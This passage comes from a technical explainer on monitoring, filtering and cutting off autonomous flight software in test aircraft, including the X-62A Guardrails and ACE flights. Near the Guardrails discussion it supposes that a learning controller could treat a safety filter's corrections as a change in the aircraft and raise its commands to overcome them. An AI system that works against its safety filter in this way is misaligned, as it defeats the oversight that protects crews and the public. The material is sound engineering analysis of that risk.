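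Conformal prediction sets this threshold. The team scores each of the N unsafe examples by comparing it with the rest of the data, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the team accepts missing a fraction ε of unsafe runs, the threshold is the score in position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 unsafe examples and an accepted miss rate of 10%, k is 46. A new unsafe run is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the chance that it scores at or below the 46th example is at least 46/51, or about 90%.

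Feldman and colleagues built the monitor 10 times, each time from a new set of 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 others. The share of late or missing alerts stayed below the chosen miss rate. Across the range of miss rates, the monitor also raised no alert in most safe runs. It did worse without its prediction stage. This result supports acting on the aircraft's predicted state rather than its current one.

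The guarantee covers only missed alerts, so the team still has to measure how many false alerts it gets. It also holds only if the real aircraft is typical of the simulated range. A test flight might reveal a flaw that nobody included in the simulation, and the guaranteed miss rate would not apply to an aircraft with that flaw.

With N unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate that the method can guarantee without alerting all the time is 1/(N + 1). This is about 2% for the 50 examples in the study. A rate of one in a thousand would need 999 unsafe examples, which simulation can supply but flight tests cannot.

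The study's 0.25-second warning was meant to give the pilot time to react, but that is very short for a person. In test dives, the Air Force does not count a person as a backup when the margin is below 1.5 seconds. An automatic cut-off could make much better use of such a short warning, although the study did not test one. A longer warning would require predicting further ahead, which would be less accurate and would probably cause more false alerts.

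A simpler method did better than the full monitor. It predicted the sideways acceleration 0.25 seconds ahead and gave an alert if the prediction exceeded a threshold set with the same conformal calibration. So there is little reason to use the more complex score for a limit that engineers can write as a number. Feldman and colleagues developed that score for limits that are hard to write down, such as when the only evidence of danger is that pilots chose to stop.

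## Can commands be corrected instead of cut off?

Cutting off the autonomy removes the danger, but it also ends the test point. If a limit trips 10 seconds into a planned 60-second manoeuvre, the team loses the other 50 seconds of data. Engineers learn nothing about the software from the recovery action that follows, and the crew has to set up the manoeuvre again.

Trips also keep the software away from the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres at which the aircraft can safely fly. The trip threshold lies inside the safety limit, so the autonomy never flies in the band between them. This is a serious drawback if the software is meant to work there, for example by turning a fighter as hard as the airframe allows. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that such trips become too restrictive as autonomous systems take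 on more demanding manoeuvres.

The alternative is a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as much as needed and passes safe commands through unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues describe one at the Robotarium, a laboratory where people submit code over the internet to control a swarm of small wheeled robots. Checking every program in advance would take the operators too long, so a filter adjusts commands that would make robots collide, and otherwise the experiment runs as written.

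### The safe set

An aircraft can be within every limit and still be moving too fast to stay there. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, which contains only the states from which the aircraft can stay within the limits. They describe the set with a number h, the margin, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside.

Take a multirotor flying straight at a geofence. If d is its distance from the fence, v its speed and a its strongest braking, then

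h = d − v² / (2a)

The drone needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. When it is 60 metres from the fence, it has a margin of 37.5 metres. At 22.5 metres from the fence, the margin is zero and it must brake fully at once.

A control barrier function is a margin of this kind with one further property: from every state in the safe set, the aircraft has some command available that stops h from shrinking too fast. In its simplest form, the rule is

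rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the aircraft is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. With α at 0.5 per second, the drone can hold its speed until h falls to 30 metres, because the rule then allows the margin to shrink by 15 metres a second. If it were still flying that fast with h at 10 metres, it would have to brake at two-thirds of its maximum. At each update, the filter searches for the command closest to the autonomy's that obeys the rule.

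Fixed-wing aircraft are harder to handle because their commands affect position indirectly. A roll command changes the bank angle, the bank changes the heading, and the new heading takes the aircraft away from the fence. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) built a filter with margins that account for this sequence. In simulation, it kept an aircraft away from both a geofence and other aircraft.

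Their proof assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however extreme. Real aircraft have limited control power, and the team notes that capping the commands loses the formal guarantee. It tuned the filter to keep the commands reasonable in the simulations. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that a margin is a control barrier function when control limits are tight.

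### Blending in a backup manoeuvre

With a backup manoeuvre, the filter doesn't need the whole safe set calculated in advance. Like some switching monitors, it repeatedly simulates a trusted manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It then sets h to the smallest margin anywhere along the predicted path, including at the end, where the aircraft must reach a state in which it can remain. If h is positive, the aircraft has at least one safe manoeuvre within its control limits.

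Searching for the closest safe command takes a lot of computation with this kind of margin, because the filter must also calculate how the predicted path would shift if any part of the starting state changed. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) write that an aircraft model with n quantities requires n + n² equations. A model with eight quantities needs 72, compared with eight for simulating the manoeuvre alone. They add that certification requirements may also exclude methods that solve large optimisation problems in flight.

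Blending avoids the search by mixing the autonomy's command with the backup's:

k = (1 − λ)·k_desired + λ·k_backup

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

Here k is the command that reaches the aircraft, k_desired is the command from the autonomy or pilot, and k_backup is the command that would fly the backup manoeuvre. The weight λ is the backup's share of control, which is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin falls to zero. The designer chooses β, which sets how late λ grows as the margin shrinks.

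For example, suppose the autonomy commands a left roll of 20 degrees per second, towards a geofence, while the backup commands the same roll rate to the right. The margin is measured in seconds, and β is 0.5 per second.

| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Roll command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.01 | 19.7° per second left |
| 6 s | 0.05 | 18.0° per second left |
| 4 s | 0.14 | 14.6° per second left |
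| 2 s | 0.37 | 5.3° per second left |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 4.3° per second right |
| 0 s | 1.00 | 20.0° per second right |

At 1.4 seconds the two commands cancel out and the aircraft holds its bank angle. Doubling β moves that point to 0.7 seconds, which gives the autonomy more freedom but makes the change of control more abrupt. If the autonomy also commanded a right roll of 20 degrees per second, blending would not change the command at any margin.

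The method is provably safe because the margin cannot become negative without first reaching zero, and at zero the aircraft flies the pure backup manoeuvre, which breaks no limit from there. The mixture stays within the control limits because it lies between two commands that the aircraft can carry out. All of this assumes that the simulated manoeuvre matches the real one.

Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, tested blending on a remotely piloted racing drone, with the filter running on a 10-gram microcontroller. The pilot flew towards a geofence at 104 km/h and kept commanding the drone forward. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and stopped 1.7 metres short, an average deceleration of about 3g. In another test, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell until the filter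 stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

Each calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds, so the filter could run 400 times a second. An earlier version tended to leave the drone stuck near the boundary, where the pilot has little authority left. The new backup therefore moves the drone inwards before stopping it.

Blending weakens every command that differs from the backup's, even a harmless one to fly faster along the boundary, which is a drawback when testing at the edge of the envelope. The racing-drone team acknowledges that a filter that searches for the closest safe command does better there, because it can leave motion along the boundary unchanged.

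### Guardrails on the crewed X-62A

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues and the Air Force's Test Pilot School tested a blending filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries pilots. They made five flights with 14 test points at Edwards Air Force Base. A human pilot flew the jet and deliberately tried to break the limits. The team believes this was the first use of a control barrier function method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

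Guardrails adjusted two commands, roll rate and load factor. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The turn led away from a geofence and kept the aircraft from crossing an altitude ceiling or floor. When several limits applied, the filter used the smallest margin.

The load factor had to stay between 0.2g and 4g. For this limit, Guardrails capped the command at those values instead of using blending. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4g, the command that reached the aircraft stayed at 4g.

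The team set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and pushed against the ceiling, then the floor, but the jet stayed between them. The backup's share of control never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. That share fell quickly when the pilot steered away from the ceiling.

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary until Guardrails banked the jet and turned it parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the closed airspace for about 25 seconds. The backup had almost full control during that time, and the jet kept flying alongside the boundary.

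The tests that combined limits were more demanding. In one, the pilot approached the geofence and the altitude floor together, with the nose about five degrees down, and Guardrails banked the jet to about 60 degrees while pulling up. In another, which also enforced the load factor limit, the jet banked to 75 degrees beside the geofence. A level turn at that angle needs 1 / cos 75°, or about 3.9g, so the 4g limit left almost no margin to climb.

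The pilot then turned away, rolled hard back towards the geofence and lowered the nose. Guardrails prevented the jet from crossing the geofence a second time. At the floor, it let the pilot pull up but capped the command at 4g. The last published test repeated such attacks for 10 minutes.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points, with a reported success rate of 100%. This is good evidence that blending works on a full-size jet when someone is trying to defeat it. However, the attacks were planned and tested the filter on only three kinds of limit.

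### What the Guardrails tests left unsolved

The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter's model treats the jet's response as a simple lag that never overshoots, so capping the command should have been enough, but the real jet overshot. A lower cap, such as 3.7g to protect a 4g limit, would allow for the overshoot but reduce some of the performance the filter was meant to preserve.

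When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the jet bounced gently up and down. As the margin shrank, the backup's share of control rose and the jet moved away from the limit. The share then fell, and the pilot pushed back again. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but the team chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

van Wijk and colleagues reproduced this kind of oscillation in a simple simulation. They then replaced the fixed formula for λ with a calculation of the smallest backup share that still obeys the barrier rule, and the oscillation disappeared. Their method has a formula for the answer, so it does not need to solve an optimisation problem numerically in flight. They tested it on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft too, but not on a real one.

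The racing-drone study had found the opposite in a pendulum simulation. The filter that searched for the closest safe command oscillated near the boundary when tuned aggressively, and the blended one did not. Both kinds of filter can evidently oscillate, and tuning matters at least as much as the method.

The guardrails also activated relatively far from the altitude floor. Like a cut-off, a filter can therefore keep an aircraft away from the edge of its envelope, though less abruptly. The team suggests improving the backup manoeuvres or retuning λ.

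The predictions came from a simplified model that treated the jet as a point, ignored wind and assumed an angle of attack of zero. It also left out changes in airspeed, since Guardrails did not control the throttle. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, which is a hazard even if it holds its altitude. The team suggests adding limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent this.

The paper presents Guardrails as a way to supervise AI agents as well as human pilots, but all the tests on the X-62A used a human pilot. A pilot knows that the filter is there and understands why the jet is not responding, but a controller that learns during the flight might adapt to the filter's corrections as if the aircraft had changed and increase its commands to compensate. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a learning controller that avoids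 such adverse interactions with its filter.

Most flight evidence for filters that correct learned software comes from small drones. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor through a forest at up to 7.5 metres a second. A neural network steered using a depth camera, and a barrier-function filter corrected the network's commands to avoid the nearest obstacle. Each filter calculation took about 0.09 milliseconds on average.

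*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested a neural network controller and a run time assurance filter on quadrotors standing in for spacecraft. The network and filter handled real-world disturbances, but the filter still needed minor improvements to assure safety in every scenario.

### Filtering and cutting off compared

| | Cutting off | Filtering |
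|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Holds if the trip comes in time and the recovery works | Also depends on how well the model predicts flight close to the limit, possibly for minutes |
| Complexity | A threshold check or a simulated recovery, then a switch | A simulated recovery or barrier function, then blending or a search at every update |
| Ease of approval | Easier, with a standard written around it | Harder, especially if the filter solves optimisation problems in flight |
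| Test data | Stops at the trip, but all earlier data come from the autonomy alone | Continues, but mixes the autonomy's behaviour with the filter's |

In theory, a blending filter can give as strong a safety guarantee as a switching monitor. Both can use the same backup manoeuvre and safe set, and both give the backup full control when no safety margin remains. In practice, the filter lets the aircraft stay near the limit for longer, so a gust or model error has more time to push it past the limit.

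A filter's complexity makes approval harder because the filter is part of the trusted software that engineers must verify. They can test a cut-off's recovery as one fixed manoeuvre, but a filter produces a continuous range of mixtures, and a team cannot fly them all. It has to rely on a mathematical proof and check that the real aircraft behaves as the proof assumes. Hobbs and colleagues treat switching as the near-term path to certification, but note that the second edition of F3269 opens the way to filters.

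A filter can save many test points when the team is measuring how an aircraft handles near its limits, but it can make poor software look good when the team is evaluating the autonomy. The 25 seconds that the X-62A flew alongside its geofence show what Guardrails can do, but almost nothing about what the pilot's commands would have done without it.

A team using a filter should record the autonomy's original command, the altered command and the backup's share of it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long a safety system is in control and how much it changes the commands, to judge whether it interferes too much. These measurements would also show how heavily the autonomy relies on the filter. For the first flights of unfamiliar software, a trip is probably more useful than a filter, because it marks clearly where the software went wrong.

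### The cut-off behind the filter

A filter can fail to find a safe command, for instance after a gust has pushed the aircraft outside the safe set. When this happens, the filter for small drones in Llanes and Coogan's *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability* hands full control to its backup, as the same group's two-drone system did. The fallback in *FastBridge* (2026), a filter for fast quadrotors, also flies its backup manoeuvre, a stop to a hover, without blending.

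These fallbacks are cut-offs, but they run inside the filter, so they cannot help if its program freezes or uses a wrong position. The aircraft therefore still needs an independent safety monitor.

Like a monitor, a filter protects only the limits its designers built into it. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows this in a simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft. A filter for roll rate and sideslip kept both within bounds but let the sideways load factor reach 0.00975g, which exceeded its limit. A filter that also covered load factor kept it to 0.00771g. These loads are tiny, but a filter could fail to enforce a dangerous limit in the same way. The crewed X-62A has its own safety trips for many limits that Guardrails did not cover.

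The cut-off's threshold has to allow for the small overshoots that occur when the filter is working normally. During the Guardrails tests, a cut-off at 4g would have tripped on these overshoots. One at 4.5g would probably not have, but it would be acceptable only if the airframe and the people on board could tolerate the extra load.

Geofences are harder, because the filter uses up the margin that a recovery needs. If the filter fails while holding the aircraft at the edge of the safe set, the cut-off has no time to act. If the monitor needs two seconds to detect the failure and start the recovery, the filter must keep the aircraft at least two seconds from the edge, which gives up some of the airspace that the filter was supposed to make available.

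A cut-off can also limit how long the autonomy relies on the filter. For example, the monitor could disengage the autonomy if the backup's share stays above 0.9 for 10 seconds. The pilot who pushed against the X-62A's geofence was following instructions, but an autonomy that did the same for 25 seconds would probably have a fault, and the team would learn little by letting it continue.

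## What must the human be able to stop?

A person can notice trouble that no written limit covers, such as a light aircraft straying into the range or software chasing the wrong target. But people react slowly, so a test team has to decide which dangers it can leave to a person and which need an automatic cutoff. That decision depends partly on where the person sits.

### Three ways to step in

A safety pilot on board can look outside, feel the aircraft move and fly it by hand even if every radio fails. But a crash would probably kill the pilot.

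A remote safety pilot with a direct control link can also fly the aircraft by hand, as the XQ-58A's safety pilot could. This pilot sees only what the cameras and instruments send down, and loses control when the link drops.

A supervisor who can only send a stop command cannot steer the aircraft. The command starts the recovery action stored on board, so it works like one more trip threshold, except that a person decides when it trips. It helps when the autonomy does something dangerous that no limit covers, but not if the recovery action is itself faulty.

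### Reaction time and radio delay

To stop a danger, a person has to notice it, decide that it is real and move a control. Suppose this takes a pilot 1.5 seconds. In test dives, the Air Force does not count a human as a backup when the margin is shorter than that. A supervisor watching several aircraft might need 3 seconds.

Radio adds a delay in each direction, because the picture has to come down before the command can go up. Over a direct link of 100 kilometres, the signal takes less than a thousandth of a second, and most of the delay comes from the equipment that encodes video and queues messages. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal relayed through one travels at least 72,000 kilometres each way. That takes 0.24 seconds, or about half a second for the round trip.

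The table applies these delays to two encounters. In the first, two jets fly towards each other. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in mock dogfights the crewed X-62A and a crewed F-16 came as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour". That is probably their closing speed, or 1,760 feet per second, since two jets flying nose to nose at 600 miles per hour each would produce it. In the second, a wingman closes on its lead at 10 feet per second, the desired maximum in the Have Leash study when the two were 100 to 300 feet apart.

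| Who reacts | Total delay | Gap lost, head-on pass | Gap lost, joining formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | 1.5 s | 2,640 ft | 15 ft |
| Remote pilot, satellite link | 2.0 s | 3,520 ft | 20 ft |
| Supervisor, satellite link | 3.5 s | 6,160 ft | 35 ft |

In the head-on pass, the jets would close the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. If they were on a collision course at that point, even the pilot on board would react too late. The protection has to come earlier, from setting up the pass so that the paths stay apart and from rules that both sides follow.

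When a wingman joins a formation, all three people have time to act only if the approach stays slow. If faulty software 100 feet from the lead suddenly accelerated towards it at 2g, the aircraft would collide in about 1.6 seconds, leaving the pilot on board a tenth of a second to move the jet. Whether a person can act as the backup therefore depends on the most violent maneuver the software can command. Automatic limits on load factor and roll rate help here too, because they slow the worst case enough for a pilot to handle it.

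Test teams have relied on people for this job before. Hobbs and colleagues describe Have Raider, a 2015 study that put a conventional formation-joining controller on the jet now called the X-62A. The aircraft's automatic system for avoiding midair collisions only recorded when it would have acted, so the safety pilot was the main protection.

In the Have Leash plan, the safety pilot also takes over whenever other traffic comes near, and the pilots end the test if conditions go beyond what the team foresaw. A person can't easily catch faults in what the automatic monitor tracks, including the sideslip angle and how fast the control surfaces move. The load on a fighter's wings can also go from normal to dangerous in about a second.

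### The safety trips on the crewed X-62A

The best-documented combination of a safety pilot and automatic trips is on the crewed X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School has long used to imitate other aircraft. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes a second flight control system that runs in parallel with the F-16's own. Once the crew engages it in the air, it has almost full authority over the control surfaces and thrust. The pilot in the front seat flies through this system, and a safety pilot in the back seat can take over at any time.

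By 2005 the safety pilot had an automatic backup with four redundant channels, according to *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from Calspan, which supports the jet. The pilot in the front seat does not need to be qualified to fly an F-16, according to the brochure.

The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that engineers first proved the automatic trips in the late 1990s and that the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, the trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. In 2022 the Air Force installed new computers that could run machine learning software, but it did not change the trips.

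The recovery works because the F-16 keeps its original flight control computer. The experimental system runs alongside it, as Calspan (2022) explains, and either the safety pilot or the aircraft can disengage the experimental system.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, wrote its handbook on time safety margin and was a safety pilot for the flights under AI control. He told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath", because things still seem to be going wrong at first and then slowly improve. He called the experience "disconcerting". A jet that was rolling or pitching hard when the controller lost authority takes time to settle, and a pilot who grabs the stick immediately might make matters worse. The pilot also has to tell a slow recovery from a failing one while the two look much alike.

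### Why the testers called the flights low risk

Gray said that every AI flight test had been "low risk", which he defined as no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. He attributed this to the trips, which he said protect the aircraft very well, even from "completely unproven" software.

This argument is strong for loss of control and structural damage. The trips respond to what the jet is doing, whether a student's design or a neural network caused it. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* reports 30 years of demonstrated protection. Most of those years came before the jet carried machine learning software, but the list of physical limits is the same.

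The argument is weaker for collisions. In Have Leash, for example, the filter and the safety pilot, rather than the trips, are responsible for preventing collisions. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* lists code that helps avoid midair collisions among the jet's protections. However, it describes the safety trips as part of the AI agents, whereas The Air Current and Calspan place them in the aircraft. Protections inside an agent might change whenever a developer revised the agent.

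Dogfighting is also dangerous with people at the controls. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the school's commandant, James Valpiani, pointed to dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades. "No greater than normal" is therefore a modest standard in a dogfight, and for collisions it depends on the people and the training rules as well as the trips.

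The trips also save time. In Ball's *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*, the school's Chris Cotting says a team can go from basic design through a simulator test to a flight in one day, compared with months under the normal process. One student project used this freedom to fly a controller that adapts to an aircraft in flight, and to test it in configurations that are normally unsafe.

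### The Air Combat Evolution record

The AI flights began with 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. Two programmes shared them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, AI agents dogfought simulated opponents. In the laboratory's own programme, AI agents fought a simulated opponent at longer range. Engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes, and in several cases pilots finished tests for both within hours of each other. An official from the laboratory's programme credited the automatic safety trips with letting the team update an agent and fly it again the same day without raising new safety questions.

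ACE had completed 21 test flights by September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the crewed X-62A flew its first dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. ACE's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either. In remarks published by The Debrief, Valpiani said there were "no violations of the training rules".

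This is good evidence that experienced pilots, sitting in the jet and watching closely, saw nothing they needed to stop. Before it flew, the software had trained in billions of simulated runs, and the developers had added rules against overloading the airframe.

The record does not show that the software stayed within every limit. An automatic trip disengages the controller without anyone touching the switch, so a flight with several trips could still count as one in which no pilot had to step in. The published accounts do not give the number of trips. The statement about training rules does not rule out trips either, because those rules cover matters such as separation and minimum altitude, and an agent could trip the system with too much sideslip at a safe height and distance.

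The number of flights is also small. If the true chance of needing a pilot to take over were 13% per flight, 21 flights without a takeover would still happen about one time in 20. Since the team kept changing the software, no single version flew all 21. More flights followed, with about two dozen since the first dogfight by May 2024, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*. The Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat on one of them, and the U.S. Air Force says neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

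Valpiani also said that the jet's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risk". Gray's "low risk" probably referred to a different kind of risk. Technical risk is the chance that the software does its job badly, and good trips let a team accept a lot of it without putting the crew in much more danger.

### HAVE HOLIDAYS and HAVE HEAT

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran two test programmes in parallel on the crewed X-62A. One of them, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within operational limits set by the user, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The jet also carried an autonomous agent from an outside developer.

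The Air Force has not published results or explained whether the new rules cut off the agent or correct its commands, as the Guardrails filter did on the same jet in 2024. The 200 older limits describe what the jet can safely do, whereas a limit set by the user can reflect what a supervisor wants on a particular day, so a person who can set one before the flight has fewer problems to catch during it.

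HAVE HEAT gave the software a larger role in choosing where to fly. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet across eight flights, in which an AI agent steered the X-62A using data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*. The AI also locked onto targets by itself in HAVE HEAT. In the 2024 dogfights, human operators had done this while the AI flew, according to a spokesman cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

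This creates a danger that a trip would probably miss, because an agent that locked onto the wrong aircraft could fly a smooth intercept within all 200 limits. A safety pilot who knew where the T-38 was could see the mistake and stop it. The 27 intercepts are evidence that the software can do the task repeatedly, but the accounts of HAVE HEAT mention neither trips nor takeovers, so they give little evidence of how much supervision it needed.

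The school expects to finish installing a new radar on the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to resume flights, with more complex tests, in early 2027.

### What changes with nobody on board

Chris Ristich of the Air Force Research Laboratory, quoted by Kohler, said that teams explore new AI behaviour on the crewed X-62A, then use uncrewed flights for final validation. The record from the crewed flights does not fully apply to uncrewed aircraft, because it reflects the software, the trips and an alert pilot working together.

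On the crewed X-62A, a trip needs to steady the jet only until the person in the back seat takes the controls. An uncrewed aircraft has to keep itself safe until a remote pilot is ready, or for much longer if the radio link has failed. The remote pilot's picture may also be half a second old. It makes sense for the aircraft to reach steady flight first, as the XQ-58A was designed to do, and then wait for the pilot to confirm the handover.

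Some limits can be relaxed when nobody is on board. Have Leash requires its safety filter to avoid manoeuvres that the human body can't tolerate, but notes that this applies only to the flight test if the system is meant for uncrewed aircraft. Other protections have to be stronger. The Have Leash crew can spot passing traffic by eye, but an uncrewed aircraft needs a chase pilot, ground radar or its own sensors. Changing a geofence in flight also needs a new procedure, because in Have Leash the change takes effect only while the safety pilot is flying. An uncrewed aircraft could wait in a holding circle instead.

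### When human and automatic commands conflict

Stopping and restarting the autonomy need different rules. A mistaken stop does little harm, so it is safe to give many people that power. In Have Leash, the ground station, the lead pilot and the wingman's crew can each stop the test. Restarting is riskier, and F3269 requires the request to go through the monitor.

Someone must still have final authority over how the aircraft flies. Hobbs and colleagues warn that two controllers of equal rank can reveal a design flaw if nothing settles conflicts between them. They give final authority on safety to the wingman's safety pilot, who should be able to see the lead at all times, whereas the lead pilot may lose sight of the wingman. The person with the best view of the danger is generally a sensible choice. On an unmanned aircraft, that might be the remote pilot for a problem with the aircraft and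 the range safety officer for a threat to people outside the test.

How the pilot's request for control is wired matters as much as its priority over the software. In the Have Leash design, a selector sends the airframe either the pilot's commands or the software's, so the two never mix. But the pilot's request passes through the same monitor that ends autonomy when a limit is broken. If that monitor froze, it could miss both the request and a broken limit. A second switch that bypasses the monitor would remove this weakness, provided the switch was simple enough not to fail in the same way.

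Link delay can make a pilot's command conflict with a recovery that has already begun. Suppose an uncrewed jet is heading for a geofence, and the monitor trips and starts a right turn. The remote pilot, on a satellite link, cannot see the turn yet and commands a left turn. If the aircraft obeyed, it would reverse its turn and might cross the boundary. The aircraft could compare the time of each command with the time of the trip, and ignore any command the pilot sent before seeing the recovery begin.

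A remote pilot who has seen the recovery should be able to cancel it, because the aircraft may be heading for something that the recovery function doesn't account for. Cancelling should take a deliberate action, such as pressing a takeover button. A partial takeover can be confusing, as with the drone that kept climbing when its pilot moved the sticks without changing flight mode. A supervisor with only a stop command should not be able to cancel a recovery, because nothing would replace it.

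### Relying on the trip

People come to depend on trips that work well. On the X-62A, some of this dependence is deliberate, since the pilot is supposed to wait for the jet to settle, and developers skip much of the usual checking because the trips are there. Dependence becomes a problem if people also trust the trips to catch dangers that the trips do not monitor, such as a wrong target.

Watching software fly well also does little to prepare a safety pilot to take over from it. The pilot may sit through dozens of flights without touching the controls and then have a second or two to act. The Have Leash study lists a distracted, overloaded or disoriented pilot among the common causes of trouble, and links that cause to five of its six hazards. The study includes loss of consciousness under heavy g in the same cause. If a trip gave control to an unconscious pilot, no one could finish the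 recovery.

Teams can reduce this risk by showing the crew whether the protection is on, intervening or faulty, as the Have Leash design does. Pilots can also practise with trips that the team provokes at a safe height, so that the first real one is not a surprise. Afterwards, the team should record automatic trips separately from pilot takeovers, and note any case in which the pilot was about to act when the trip came first. If the trip nearly always comes first, the pilot may have started waiting for it.

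## How is the cut-off layered with the aircraft's own protections and flight termination?

Neither an automatic trip nor an alert pilot will catch every problem, so test aircraft carry further protections. Each one should act only after the one before it has had time to work. When an aircraft strays towards a limit, the usual order is as follows.

| Order | Layer | What it does | What it usually costs |
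|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The autonomy's own planning | Keeps the route inside the limits | Nothing |
| 2 | The cut-off | Disengages the autonomy and starts the recovery action | The rest of the test point |
| 3 | The autopilot's protections | Turn the aircraft back at a built-in geofence, or fly it home after a lost link | The rest of the flight |
| 4 | Collision avoidance | Flies an emergency manoeuvre to miss the ground or another aircraft | A few seconds of violent flight |
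| 5 | Flight termination | Brings the aircraft down | The aircraft |

The order is only a guide. Envelope limits, which keep the aircraft from stalling or overloading its wings, are part of the autopilot but apply to every command. Collision avoidance has to stay available while the other layers act, because a recovery turn away from a geofence can take the aircraft towards a hill.

The test director can stop the autonomy long before it reaches a threshold, a remote pilot can take over from the autopilot, and the range safety officer can order flight termination at any stage. The automatic layers should stay on after a person steps in, because human pilots can also cross boundaries.

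### The autopilot's own protections

The simplest way to enforce envelope limits is to cap the commands. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the president of General Atomics, which builds one of the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, says, "To protect the aircraft, you put all the limits on the commands". He adds that scaling the limits with speed is the complicated part.

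The load factor cap must scale with speed because a wing can produce more lift at higher speed. An aircraft that stalls at speed Vs in level flight can pull a load factor of at most (V/Vs)² at speed V. If it stalls at 100 knots, it can pull 2.25g at 150 knots and 4g at 200. If its structure can take 6g, a fixed 6g cap would still let it stall at any speed below about 245 knots, so the autopilot needs a lower cap at those speeds.

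Many drone autopilots also have a built-in geofence, which is a useful backup if the safety monitor's computer freezes. The geofence normally relies on the autopilot's position estimate, so if the monitor uses the same estimate, one navigation error can make both fail.

The autopilot's third protection is the lost-link return. If the autopilot receives nothing from the ground for a set time, it flies a stored route home or to a landing place. If the set time is short, the aircraft abandons its test whenever the signal fades. A longer time lets it travel further without supervision, although an on-board cut-off still works.

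The automatic return can also fail. On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It should have flown back to its airfield by itself, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained the link and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault.

A lost-link return needs another on-board layer of protection behind it, because with the link gone, nobody on the ground can correct the return if it fails. A geofence that depends only on position and runs separately from the lost-link software could have turned the helicopter back at the edge of its test area, whatever the cause of the fault.

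### Nested boundaries around a test area

Consider the small aircraft whose recovery turn needs a margin of about 130 metres at an airspeed of 15 metres a second with a tailwind of 5 metres a second. It flies 120 metres above a 2-kilometre square of land that the range has cleared of people. The team works inwards from the edge of that land, because the outermost layer protects the public.

Flight termination has to bring the aircraft down before it reaches the edge. Cutting the engine is not enough, because an aircraft that glides 10 metres forward for each metre it descends would cover 1.2 kilometres from a height of 120 metres. The system must also force it into a steep descent. If air resistance is ignored, an object takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall from height h. From 120 metres that is 4.9 seconds, during which an aircraft with a ground speed of 20 metres a second travels about 100 metres.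 If the range safety officer needs 3 seconds to act, that adds 60 metres, and position error adds another 20.

| Boundary | Distance inside the cleared land | Reason for the gap beyond it |
|---|---|---|
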